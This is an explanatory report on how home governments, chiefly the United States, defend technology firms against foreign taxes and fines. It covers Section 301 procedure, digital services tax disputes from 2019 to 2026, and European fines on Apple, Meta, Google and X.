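# How governments shield their leading technology firms from foreign pressure

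## What it means for a government to shield a technology firm

On 23 July 2026 the European Union fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its 2022 law on fair competition for the largest online platforms. The next day President Donald Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices. He wrote in a post that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

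These disputes have become common because a handful of technology companies, most of them American or Chinese, serve users in nearly every country and fall under the laws of each. When a foreign government taxes, fines or restricts such a company, the company's home government sometimes defends it, sometimes stands aside, and sometimes imposes limits of its own. The cases that follow bear on whether foreign pressure on a dominant AI firm would lead its home government to defend it or restrain it. A dominant AI firm here means a developer so far ahead of its rivals that other firms and governments depend on its models.

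### Terms, and four possible responses

A firm's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Some writers on AI use "host state" for this, which can be confusing because investment law uses that term for the country receiving the investment. Foreign pressure is a tax, fine, order, ban, blacklisting or prosecution that another government uses or threatens to use against the firm. The home government shields the firm when it acts to block, reduce or punish that pressure, and restrains the firm when it limits what the firm may do.

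A national champion is a firm whose success its home government treats as a national interest, whether or not the state owns any of it. The US government owns no part of Google, yet Trump's post described the European fines as robbery of American companies "and, in turn, the American Taxpayer", a line The Philadelphia Inquirer also quoted in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

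A home government decides separately whether to shield a firm from a foreign government and whether to restrain the firm itself, so it has four possible responses. It can fight the foreign measure while leaving the firm free at home. It can restrain the firm without shielding it. It can do both, as the United States has with Google. The US Justice Department won monopoly cases against the company in 2024 and 2025, and the White House still attacked European competition fines on it. Or the government can do neither, in which case the firm pays, complies or appeals with its own lawyers. Each of the seven cases fits one of these responses, though some move from one to another as the dispute continues.

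Cases can be hard to classify because a president, a legislature and a regulator in the same country may disagree. Restraint that follows foreign pressure may have purely domestic causes, so timing alone does little to show that the pressure caused it. A threat is also weaker evidence of shielding than a measure in force, especially for an American administration that announces far more tariffs than it puts into effect.

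### The tools of shielding

Some of these tools need a long legal process, and others need only a signature:

- Tariffs: in July 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods, with exemptions, after an investigation that covered Brazil's practices on digital trade and electronic payments, among other things.
- Tax retaliation: Section 891 of the US tax code allows Washington to double tax rates on companies and individuals from a country that taxes American businesses in a discriminatory way.
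- Visa bans: in December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and a champion of Europe's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.
- Limits on legal or intelligence cooperation: in February 2025 two members of Congress urged the US director of national intelligence to reconsider intelligence-sharing with Britain unless London dropped an order to Apple on encrypted data.
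- Export bans: in August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added content-recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need a licence to leave China.
- Diplomatic bargaining: the US–EU trade deal of July 2025 contains language on fair treatment of American digital firms, according to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, whose remarks appear in Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025).

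The law firm Steptoe calculated that the retaliatory tax provision, Section 891, could double rates on affected foreign companies, raising the corporate rate from 21% to 42% and the tax withheld on dividends, royalties and rents from 30% to 60%.

Washington has also threatened European service companies directly. After Europe fined Google and X, Elon Musk's social network, Greer's office warned of "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named European companies that do business in America, including SAP, Spotify, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, TechInformed reported. The European Commission, the EU's executive, replied that its technology rules apply equally to all companies.

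Most of the people and companies these tools affect, including Spotify, DHL and the American importers who pay the tariffs, had no part in fining anyone. That is presumably part of the logic, because a European exporter who stands to lose American customers has a reason to lobby Brussels on Google's behalf.

### Section 301, step by step

The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs or take other measures against foreign practices it finds unfair to American commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), led by Jamieson Greer, runs the investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes the procedure and notes that "commerce" in the statute includes services and investment, so the law can protect businesses such as search engines.

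Any interested person can petition USTR to open an investigation, and USTR has 45 days to accept or refuse. USTR can also open one on its own initiative. Either way, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For example, on 16 July 2019 USTR opened an investigation of France's digital services tax, a tax on the revenue that large online firms earn from users in the country. USTR's *Section 301* page lists the documents from that case in order.

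When USTR opens an investigation, it must also ask the foreign government for consultations. If the two sides don't reach a settlement and a trade agreement covers the matter, USTR must request formal dispute proceedings under that agreement.

Next, companies, trade associations and other interested parties can file written comments and testify at a hearing before a committee of officials from several agencies, which then makes recommendations. In the French case, the hearing took place on 19 August 2019, about a month after the investigation opened.

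USTR then makes its determination, within 12 months if the case does not involve a trade agreement. In the French case, it issued a report on 2 December 2019 and a notice of determination four days later. USTR must act if it concludes that a practice violates a trade agreement, or that the practice is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce. If it finds instead that the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, it can choose whether to act.

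A European fine on an American platform would most likely fall under the discretionary heading, where the standard is easy to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026) quotes the statute, which defines an "unreasonable" practice as one that may break no international obligation but is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". So the Commission's defence that it treats all companies alike, even if true, would not settle the matter in Washington.

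After an affirmative finding, USTR can impose tariffs or other import restrictions, withdraw trade concessions, or sign a binding agreement in which the foreign government ends the practice or provides compensation. Section 301 sets no maximum tariff rate, but when action is mandatory, the measure's value has to match the burden on American commerce. The public can also comment on the proposed measure, and USTR held its second hearing in the French case on 7 January 2020. Tariffs lapse after four years unless a petitioner or the domestic industry asks to keep them.

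Governments often stop short of retaliating. USTR investigated digital services taxes in 11 jurisdictions in 2019 and 2020, found some of them discriminatory, and immediately suspended its tariff actions to allow time for negotiation. The tariffs never took effect. But a finished investigation can still serve as a threat. When Trump promised retaliation for the Google fine, Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new inquiry into European tech fines would take months, while the dormant inquiry into European digital taxes was already available.

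A foreign government that responds to a Section 301 tariff with its own tariff also risks a larger one from USTR without a new investigation. In 2018, USTR put Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, China retaliated, and USTR extended the tariffs to more Chinese goods. Importers sued over the extension, but a federal appeals court ruled for the government in September 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026.

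Section 301 gives the tariff power to the US Trade Representative (USTR), "subject to the specific direction, if any, of the President". Trump can therefore order USTR to open a case, but a social media post does not open one, and the case still needs a notice, a record and a finding. In his announcement of 24 July 2026, Trump spoke of an immediate investigation. On 2 November, the Congressional Research Service listed six Section 301 investigations opened since the start of 2025, none of which concerned European fines or the EU's digital rules.

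### Why Section 301 gained weight in 2026

For most of 2025 the administration could act much faster by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency. In February of that year Trump became the first president to use it for tariffs, first against Canada, Mexico and China and then against almost every trading partner, without a hearing or a finding about any particular foreign practice.

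On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The law's word "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing. It appears in a list with eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", none of which refers to raising revenue. The law also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading tariffs into "regulate" would make part of the statute unconstitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought tariffs were an ordinary way of regulating imports and therefore within the law's plain meaning.

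*Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts objecting to a claimed power to impose tariffs "of unlimited amount, duration, and scope". In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Roberts cited Section 301 as an example of Congress delegating tariff power properly, in explicit terms and within strict limits. That part does not bind lower courts, but it is a strong endorsement of the statute.

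Within hours of the ruling, Trump ordered a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the same Trade Act. Such a tariff can last only 150 days (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). In March USTR opened two Section 301 cases, one on excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies and the other on the failure of 60 economies to keep out goods made with forced labour (Axios, *Trump administration launches new trade investigation*, 2026). The forced-labour case led to tariffs of 10% to 12.5% in July, just as the global tariff expired. In November USTR ruled against 14 economies on manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

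Neither case is about technology firms, but a government can bargain with a tariff whatever its original purpose. In October 2026 POLITICO reported, in a passage that the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) posted online, that Washington had again warned Brussels it would keep tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. The report cited two unnamed people and the Commission declined to comment, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what American officials say openly. In April 2026 The Korea Times (2026), covering American complaints about South Korea's platform rules, reported that Washington said it preferred negotiated outcomes, with Section 301 in reserve.

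The ruling slowed the use of tariffs to shield American technology firms. When Trump threatened countries with digital services taxes with an "immediately imposed" 100% tariff in June 2026, he could no longer use the emergency law to impose it. As Brookings observed, Section 301 requires public notice, an administrative record and a legal determination before any tariff, and a foreign government can use the months this takes to negotiate or prepare its own retaliation. Importers can then ask a court to strike down the tariff as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

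Earlier Section 301 actions typically dealt with one country at a time, so it is uncertain how courts will treat the new mass investigations. An investigation of the EU's fines alone would be much more like those earlier cases, so it would probably be easier to defend than the tariffs on 60 economies.

### The memorandum on "overseas extortion"

Trump had made defending technology firms a stated policy a year before the ruling. On 21 February 2025 he signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), to the heads of the Treasury, the Commerce Department and USTR, and to his senior trade counsellor.

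The memorandum commits the administration to respond, with tariffs and other measures, whenever a foreign tax, fine or similar burden on American companies is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer" large sums or intellectual property from them to the foreign government or its favoured local firms. Because any one of these criteria is enough, a fine that treats every company alike can still count as unfair if the administration considers it too large. The memorandum does not require the administration to consider whether the American company broke the foreign law.

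Its list of grievances begins with digital services taxes, followed by regulations that burden American companies more than local ones, limits on moving data across borders, rules that make streaming services pay for local productions, and fees for using telecoms networks. The text does not name the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users. According to Steptoe, an accompanying fact sheet named both.

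Most of the work went to USTR. It had to decide whether to renew its Section 301 investigations of digital taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, and whether to pursue Canada and others. It also had to set up a way for American businesses to report foreign taxes and rules that harm them. The Treasury had to determine whether any country's taxes would justify retaliation under Section 891. USTR, the Treasury and the Commerce Department had to identify other harmful practices and investigate whether European or British rules push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech. Most of the reports were due by 1 April 2025.

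The memorandum imposed no tariff, tax or sanction. Every response it promised still needed a separate legal basis. Steptoe expected the main ones to be Section 301 and Section 891, with the emergency-powers law available for quicker action, but the Supreme Court has since barred the use of that law for tariffs. A final clause rules out any enforceable claim against the government, so Google could not sue the White House for failing to defend it. On digital taxes, the memorandum asked USTR only to decide whether to reopen the old cases. In November 2026, some twenty months later, the Congressional Research Service still described reopening them as something the administration had said it would consider.

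## Digital services taxes and American tariff threats, 2019 to 2026

Digital services taxes are the first grievance listed in the memorandum, and the dispute over them is the oldest. Since 2019, American administrations of both parties have investigated them, threatened tariffs and negotiated. Canada and India have since dropped their taxes, while Britain and France have kept theirs. The United States has not yet collected any tariffs imposed over a digital services tax.

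### How the tax works

France adopted its digital services tax in July 2019. It takes 3% of what a company earns from French users through targeted advertising, the sale of user data and online marketplaces. A company owes the tax only if these services bring in at least €750 million a year worldwide and at least €25 million in France, according to the announcement of USTR's investigation into the tax (USTR, 2019).

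A platform's French revenue is hard to isolate, since a German advertiser may pay an American company to reach someone in Lyon. French law estimates it by multiplying the worldwide revenue from a service by the French share of its users. Suppose a marketplace earns €10 billion worldwide and 5% of its users are in France. Its French revenue counts as €500 million, and it owes 3% of that, or €15 million. A company with €24 million of French revenue owes nothing, however much it earns elsewhere.

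Britain's digital services tax has been in force since April 2020 at a rate of 2%. It applies to companies whose digital services revenue exceeds £500 million worldwide and £25 million in Britain. The first £25 million of British revenue is exempt, so a company that earns £525 million from British users pays 2% of £500 million, or £10 million.

Because the tax falls on revenue, the share of profit it takes depends on the company's margin. A 3% tax takes a tenth of the profit from a company with a 30% margin and half from one with a 6% margin. A company that loses money still has to pay. Most economists would call that a bad way to tax a business. The governments concerned did not much dispute this, but they taxed revenue because they could not tax the profit.

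Under the usual international rules, a country taxes a foreign company's profit only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. An online platform can serve millions of people without one. Stan (2026) writes in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* that Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta "book vast sales in Europe but little taxable profit there". Governments also need money, and a growing share of their economic activity takes place on American platforms.

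The European Commission proposed an EU-wide version in 2018, also at 3%. EU tax laws need every member state's agreement, and a few governments, including Ireland's, refused. France then introduced its own tax, and other countries followed. By June 2026, roughly half of the European members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax. The count is from the Tax Foundation, an American research group, as reported in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026).

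### Do the thresholds discriminate against American firms?

The French law does not mention nationality, but USTR objected that it covered services "where U.S. firms are global leaders" and that statements by French officials suggested it was aimed at American companies. French ministers had indeed promoted it as a tax on "GAFA", the initials of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

The thresholds and the list of taxed services together determine which companies pay. A high worldwide threshold spares a French start-up that earns all its money at home. The list omits music and video subscriptions, a business in which Europe has a large company, Spotify. The American technology industry still argues that such rules favor European companies. Peters (2026), in *Digital Services Tax*, a statement for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the EU's latest proposal is formally neutral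 but discriminatory in practice, because its thresholds would fall mostly on successful companies from outside the EU.

However, OECD governments already used the €750 million threshold to decide which multinationals must report their profits country by country, so France did not invent it to target Google. A high threshold also spares small businesses the expense of compliance, which is normal for a tax. Companies from other countries pay too. The same industry statement warns that the EU levy would "capture many EU champions", including retailers and media groups that depend on advertising. That may be a good argument against the levy, but it weakens the charge that the levy is aimed at Americans.

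The National Audit Office, which checks public spending in Britain, found that 18 groups of companies paid Britain's digital services tax in its first year and that five of them paid about 90% of it. One would expect similar concentration from any tax on an industry with a few giant firms, most of which are American in this case. A special tax on luxury handbags would fall mainly on French and Italian companies, and the French government would no doubt object.

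Unlike the French and British taxes, India's applied only to companies based outside the country. Crowell's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, put the threshold at about $250,000 of revenue. An Indian competitor of any size paid nothing, so the tax discriminated against foreign companies by its terms. The case against France and Britain depends more on motive and effect, and the evidence is stronger against France. Whether a tax discriminates matters less under Section 301 than it might, because USTR can also act against a practice that is merely "unreasonable".

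### From the French case to the truce of 2021

USTR announced its investigation of France on 10 July 2019, the day before the French Senate was due to vote on the tax. In December it concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed duties of up to 100% on about $2.4 billion of French goods, including sparkling wine, cheese and handbags. Trump and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to a pause in January 2020. France put off collecting the tax, and the United States held back the duties while the OECD worked on a common solution.

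The taxes kept spreading despite the pause. On 2 June 2020 USTR opened cases on ten more jurisdictions: Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, the European Union, India, Indonesia, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain. Several had only discussed a tax, so Washington was trying to deter new taxes as well as remove existing ones.

That summer USTR settled on a milder penalty for France, a 25% duty on $1.3 billion of goods such as cosmetics and handbags, and delayed it until January 2021. France resumed collecting its tax at the end of 2020. USTR suspended the duty anyway, just as it was due to start, saying it wanted to coordinate its response to all the digital services taxes.

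President Joe Biden took office that month and continued the policy. His trade representative, Katherine Tai, closed the cases on Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU and Indonesia, which had not adopted a tax. In June 2021 Tai announced 25% tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from the other six countries and suspended them the same day.

The suspension gave the OECD talks time to finish. In October 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan with two "pillars". The first would let countries tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits according to where their customers are, even if the companies have no office there. In return, governments would withdraw their digital services taxes. The second pillar would set a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%.

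Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain made a separate deal with Washington that let them keep their taxes until the first pillar took effect. If a company paid more in the meantime than it would have owed under the new rules, it could set the difference against its later tax bills in that country. In exchange, the United States cancelled the tariffs. Turkey and India agreed to similar terms in November.

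It was a sensible bargain, but it depended on a treaty that never came into force. The first pillar needed American ratification, which takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and no administration came close to getting one. The truce expired at the end of June 2024. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. In November 2026 Macron said that Europe had "every right" to a digital levy and that the United States did not keep to OECD tax agreements, according to *Politico* (Хартия'97, 2026), a Belarusian news site's Russian summary of a Politico report.

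### What changed between administrations

Both American parties have opposed these taxes. In June 2019 Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, jointly urged the Treasury to consider retaliating against France. The Biden administration kept the first Trump administration's findings and prepared tariffs based on them. When Canada passed its own tax in 2024, the Biden administration requested formal consultations under the North American trade agreement, the first step towards a legal case.

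The three administrations used different methods. Biden's officials used tariffs to set a deadline for negotiations, kept them roughly in proportion to the tax, and offered an international agreement that would give foreign governments some of the revenue they wanted. The first Trump administration followed much the same legal procedure but proposed higher rates and had less patience with the OECD. In his second term, Trump has mostly abandoned both the legal procedure and the effort to keep tariffs proportionate. He threatens a country's whole trade with America in social media posts and offers nothing to replace the revenue its government would lose by dropping the tax.

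Democrats may now be less united on the issue, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one member's remark. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, told Europeans in November 2026 not to go easy on big technology companies, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises the same Politico report.

### Canada and India withdraw

Canada's digital services tax took 3% of a company's annual revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million, and it applied retroactively from the start of 2022. The first payments, covering several years, were due on 30 June 2025. Companies expected to owe about $2 billion.

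On 27 June Trump said he was ending all trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax and would set a tariff on Canadian goods within a week. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government said it would repeal the tax and halted collection, and talks resumed. No other government in these disputes has yielded to a threat so quickly or so clearly.

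Canada gained little from the repeal, which removed one American complaint but left the others in place. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement that Ontario had paid for.

India had charged foreign companies 6% on online advertising since 2016 and 2% on online sales since 2020. It ended the 2% charge in August 2024 and the 6% charge on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced his worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs. The timing suggests that India was trying to appease the United States in advance, although Indian officials had long described the charges as temporary. By the end of August 2025, the United States was imposing tariffs of 50% on Indian goods, including 25 percentage points because India bought Russian oil.

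### The "revenge tax" and the G7 arrangement

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a tax bill whose Section 899 would have raised American taxes on people, companies and governments from countries with "unfair foreign taxes". The version that the House of Representatives passed in May would have added five percentage points a year to the normal rates, up to a maximum of twenty. It automatically counted digital services taxes as unfair, along with the part of the OECD's minimum tax that lets other countries collect the difference when an American company pays less than 15% at home.

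The proposed "revenge tax," as investors called it, alarmed Wall Street as much as foreign governments, because it would have made American shares and businesses less attractive to the foreigners who own many of them. For foreign governments, it was more worrying than a tariff in one respect, because it would have applied to banks and pension funds that export no goods.

On 26 June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with the rest of the G7 and asked Congress to remove the clause, which it did. The G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from the main parts of the minimum tax because the United States already had one of its own. The wider group of countries in the OECD talks accepted this "side-by-side" system in January 2026.

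The other G7 governments therefore made a real concession, giving up a claim to tax American multinationals to protect their own investors from a law that Congress had not yet passed. But the arrangement did not cover digital services taxes. Britain, France and Italy kept theirs, and Trump turned on Canada, also a G7 member, the day after Bessent's announcement.

### Britain and France hold on

Britain could have traded away its digital services tax in May 2025, when it became the first country to reach an agreement with Trump on his new tariffs, but it kept the tax. In December 2025 Washington paused a technology partnership with Britain, and press reports listed the tax among several American complaints behind the decision, along with food standards. The 2% rate was still in force in June 2026, when Ingham (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, considered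 what a new threat would mean for British exporters.

France kept its digital services tax but did not increase it. In October 2025 the National Assembly voted to double the rate from 3% to 6%. The government opposed the increase, warning of American retaliation, and it was left out of the final 2026 budget. American pressure probably helped block it, though the government had no majority and was already fighting over the budget, so it had other reasons to avoid a dispute. Cases like this are easy to overlook because the tax stays in place at the same rate.

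On 15 June 2026, as France was about to host the G7 summit, Trump then threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France scrapped the whole tax. France was still charging 3% in late July, as 冯 (2026) reported in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

### The threat of 26 June 2026

Eleven days after the threat to French wine, Trump extended it to any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He wrote that these countries would face "a 100% TARIFF on any and all Goods". The tariff would take effect immediately and override any trade deal, "whether implemented, signed, or not".

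The EU had given final approval to its trade deal with Washington the day before. That deal caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, so a 100% tariff would have undone most of it. The Commission replied that it would not back down.

Trump's wording left it unclear whether his tariff threat covered existing taxes. He complained of European countries that were "close to actually doing this", and Xinhua quotes him as saying that the tariff would follow "if they proceed". Read literally, the threat covers only new taxes, and Britain, France, Italy and Spain already had theirs. Other reports took it to cover any country that keeps such a tax. The ambiguity may be deliberate, and it lets Trump leave the existing taxes alone without appearing to retreat.

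After the Supreme Court's February ruling, Trump also lacked a quick legal way to carry out his threat. He had made a similar one in August 2025, when he promised new tariffs over digital taxes and rules that he said were "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" (Associated Press, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026).

### The EU tries a tax on everyone, then returns to a digital one

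The EU needs new income for its 2028 to 2034 budget, partly to avoid asking member states for more. The Commission first looked for a tax that Washington could not call discriminatory. In early October 2026 it was preparing a flat annual charge on every large company operating in the EU, so that it would not single out the American technology giants, according to Journal du Net's *La Commission européenne envisage une taxe sur les grandes entreprises* (2026).

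Charging all large companies solved the American problem, but the charge would fall on German carmakers and French retailers as well as on Google, and European business opposed it. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders as president of the European Council, replaced the general charge with a 3% digital levy. Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) describes the change as part of a plan that also cuts the proposed budget by nearly €200 billion to win over the more frugal governments.

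The levy closely resembles the French tax. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million of worldwide turnover and at least €50 million of digital revenue in the EU from advertising, marketplaces and user data. Peters estimates it would raise €5.9 billion a year. Costa's document gives no separate estimate. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American group that opposes the levy, expects about €35 billion over seven years, or €5 billion a year. National taxes could continue alongside it, so a company might pay twice on the same French or Italian revenue.

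EU leaders discussed the plan on 26 November. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But a single government can still block an EU tax. Raw Story lists Ireland and Malta as opposed, Sweden as against new EU-wide taxes on principle, Luxembourg as concerned, the Netherlands as undecided and Germany as open to the idea. Ireland is the European base of several of the companies that would pay. Washington has told the Europeans that it opposes the levy.

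Many European countries had nonetheless become less afraid of a clash, diplomats and lawmakers told Politico, both because Trump's party had lost the midterm elections and because years of disputes had already brought much of what they feared. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one diplomat asked. In July, *Facing barbs and pressure from Trump, Europe's leaders close ranks* (Zampano and McNeil, 2026) had already described governments coordinating more closely on tariffs, which makes it harder for Trump to deal with them one at a time.

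The levy is still a draft. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) reports that leaders hope to agree on the whole budget by the end of the year and that the levy's legislation would return to ministers in 2027.

### When is it worth giving way?

A simple sum helps to compare these decisions. Let *R* be the yearly revenue from the tax, *L* the yearly loss if the United States imposes the threatened tariff, and *p* the chance that it does. A government that cares only about money should give way if

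*p* × *L* > *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / *L*.

The ratio *R* / *L* is the break-even probability. If the government thinks the tariff is likelier than that, it should repeal the tax.

Take Britain and the 100% tariff. Official figures put the revenue from the tax at about £800 million in the financial year 2024–25, and British exports of goods to the United States at about £59 billion in 2024. The loss has to be assumed. Suppose that a 100% tariff would halve those exports, a fall of £29.5 billion. The country would not be poorer by that whole amount, because some goods would find other buyers and some workers other jobs. If a quarter of the lost sales is a real loss of income, *L* is about £7.4 billion, and

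*R* / *L* = 0.8 / 7.4 ≈ 11%.

So Britain should keep its tax if it thinks the chance that Trump will carry out the threat is below about 11%. This break-even probability depends heavily on how much of each pound of lost sales counts as a loss. It falls to just under 3% if the whole pound counts and rises to 27% if only a tenth does.

The same assumptions lead to quite different results elsewhere. The Canadian revenue figure, C$7.2 billion over five years, is a forecast by Canada's parliamentary budget officer. The EU figure is the industry's estimate of the proposed levy.

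| | Tax revenue a year | Goods exports to the US, 2024 | Assumed loss from a 100% tariff | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$1.4 billion | about C$560 billion | C$70 billion | 2% |
| European Union | €5.9 billion | about €530 billion | €66 billion | 9% |
| Britain | £0.8 billion | about £59 billion | £7.4 billion | 11% |

The first row shows only how exposed Canada was, because Trump did not threaten it with a 100% tariff over its digital tax. Judging by these numbers, Canada had reason to give in to a threat that Britain could reasonably ignore.

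The same calculation shows how weak the 2021 tariffs were. Washington had prepared a 25% duty on British goods worth $887 million, or about £630 million at the time. Even if the duty had halved those sales and the exporters had found no other customers, Britain would have lost about £315 million a year. The tax raised £358 million in its first year, so the break-even probability was above 100%, and Britain was better off keeping the tax even if the tariff was certain. A proportionate tariff can compensate for a tax or punish it, but on this arithmetic it is unlikely to make repeal worthwhile. The tariffs Trump has threatened are large enough to do so, if people believe he will impose them.

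The formula leaves out several things, most seriously that repeal may not remove the risk of a tariff. Canada and India both repealed their taxes and then faced higher tariffs. The formula should instead count how much repeal lowers the chance of a tariff. If Britain thought the risk was 15% with the tax and 10% without it, repeal would lower the risk by only five percentage points, well short of the 11 points needed to justify it. A president who says that his tariffs override signed deals gives other governments less reason to repeal, because he is telling them that concessions may not protect them.

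The formula also omits the risk that a government that gives up its digital tax under pressure may face similar threats over its competition law or food standards. On the other hand, a threat can deter investment even if it is never carried out, and Washington can choose a smaller penalty that it is much more likely to impose than a 100% tariff. The tariff would fall on distillers and carmakers, who lobby, while the benefit of the tax revenue is spread thinly over all taxpayers. Domestic shops and advertisers may also end up paying part of the tax if platforms pass it on to them, as the industry says they do.

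### Which governments gave way

| Jurisdiction | Tax | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% | Withdrawn in June 2025, before the first payment |
| India | 6% on advertising, 2% on online sales | Both abolished, the last in April 2025 |
| Britain | 2% | In force |
| France | 3% | In force; proposed rise to 6% not adopted |
| Italy, Spain | 3% | In force |
| Austria | 5% on online advertising | In force |
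| Turkey | 5%, down from 7.5% | In force, with a further cut planned for 2027 |
| European Union | 3% | Proposed; needs every member state's agreement |

Dependence on the American market explains the Canadian case best. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and Britain about a sixth. Canada also faced a deadline while it was negotiating over its most important trading relationship. Its tax had not yet raised any revenue, whereas Britain and France had been collecting and spending the revenue from theirs for years.

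India fits this pattern less well, because the United States takes only around a fifth of its exports. But its remaining tax was small and openly discriminatory, so it was easy to give up at the start of a negotiation. France, Italy, Spain and Austria had an advantage over India and Canada because the EU negotiates trade and can retaliate as a bloc. Membership does not protect them completely, since a tariff on champagne, for example, would hurt almost nobody outside France.

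Timing probably mattered too. Canada and India withdrew their taxes while Trump could still impose tariffs within days under the emergency law, and the EU revived its levy after the Supreme Court removed that power. But Britain and France kept their taxes through 2025, when the tariff risk was greatest, so the ruling cannot fully explain the pattern. Only two governments have clearly withdrawn their taxes, so the most one can conclude is that threats have worked against governments that had a great deal to lose in the American market or very little to lose by dropping the tax.

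## European fines on American platforms

Unlike a digital services tax, which a company owes regardless of its conduct, a fine punishes a company for breaking a rule. A home government that fights the fine must therefore either defend the company's conduct or deny that a foreign regulator should judge it. Between April 2025 and July 2026, the European Commission fined four American companies a total of €4.66 billion over their app stores, social networks, search results and advertising auctions. The Trump administration attacked most of these decisions, with increasingly serious threats. Yet during the same period, its Justice Department was asking an American court to break up one of the businesses that the Commission fined.

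### Six fines under three laws

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | Digital Markets Act | €500 million | Stopped app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers elsewhere |
| 23 April 2025 | Meta | Digital Markets Act | €200 million | Made users accept personalised advertising or pay |
| 5 September 2025 | Google | EU antitrust law | €2.95 billion | Favoured its own advertising exchange |
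| 5 December 2025 | X | Digital Services Act | €120 million | Misleading check marks, a poor advertising archive, obstacles for researchers |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | Digital Markets Act | €460 million | Ranked its own services above rivals' in search results |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | Digital Markets Act | €430 million | Restricted app developers on Google Play in much the same way as Apple |

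The Digital Markets Act applies only to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly reach customers without them. The Commission designates the gatekeepers and can fine them for breaching any of a fixed list of duties. Antitrust law covers any dominant company, but it requires the Commission to define a market and prove an abuse. Under all three laws, the Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and the company can appeal to the EU courts.

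The Apple fine and the smaller Google fine of July 2026 both concern "steering", which means telling an app's users that they can buy the same thing elsewhere for less. A developer who sells a €10 subscription through an app store may have to give the store as much as €3, and would rather sell the subscription for €8 on a website. The law entitles the developer to tell users about the lower price, free of charge. Apple did not comply, according to Munch's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (2025). Google may charge for bringing a developer a new customer, but its fees were too high and applied for too long, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

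The other Google fine of that day was for placing its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results at the top of the page or displaying them with pictures and filters that rival services did not get. Meta broke the law by giving Facebook and Instagram users only two options, personalised advertising or a paid subscription. The law requires a version of the service that uses less of their personal data.

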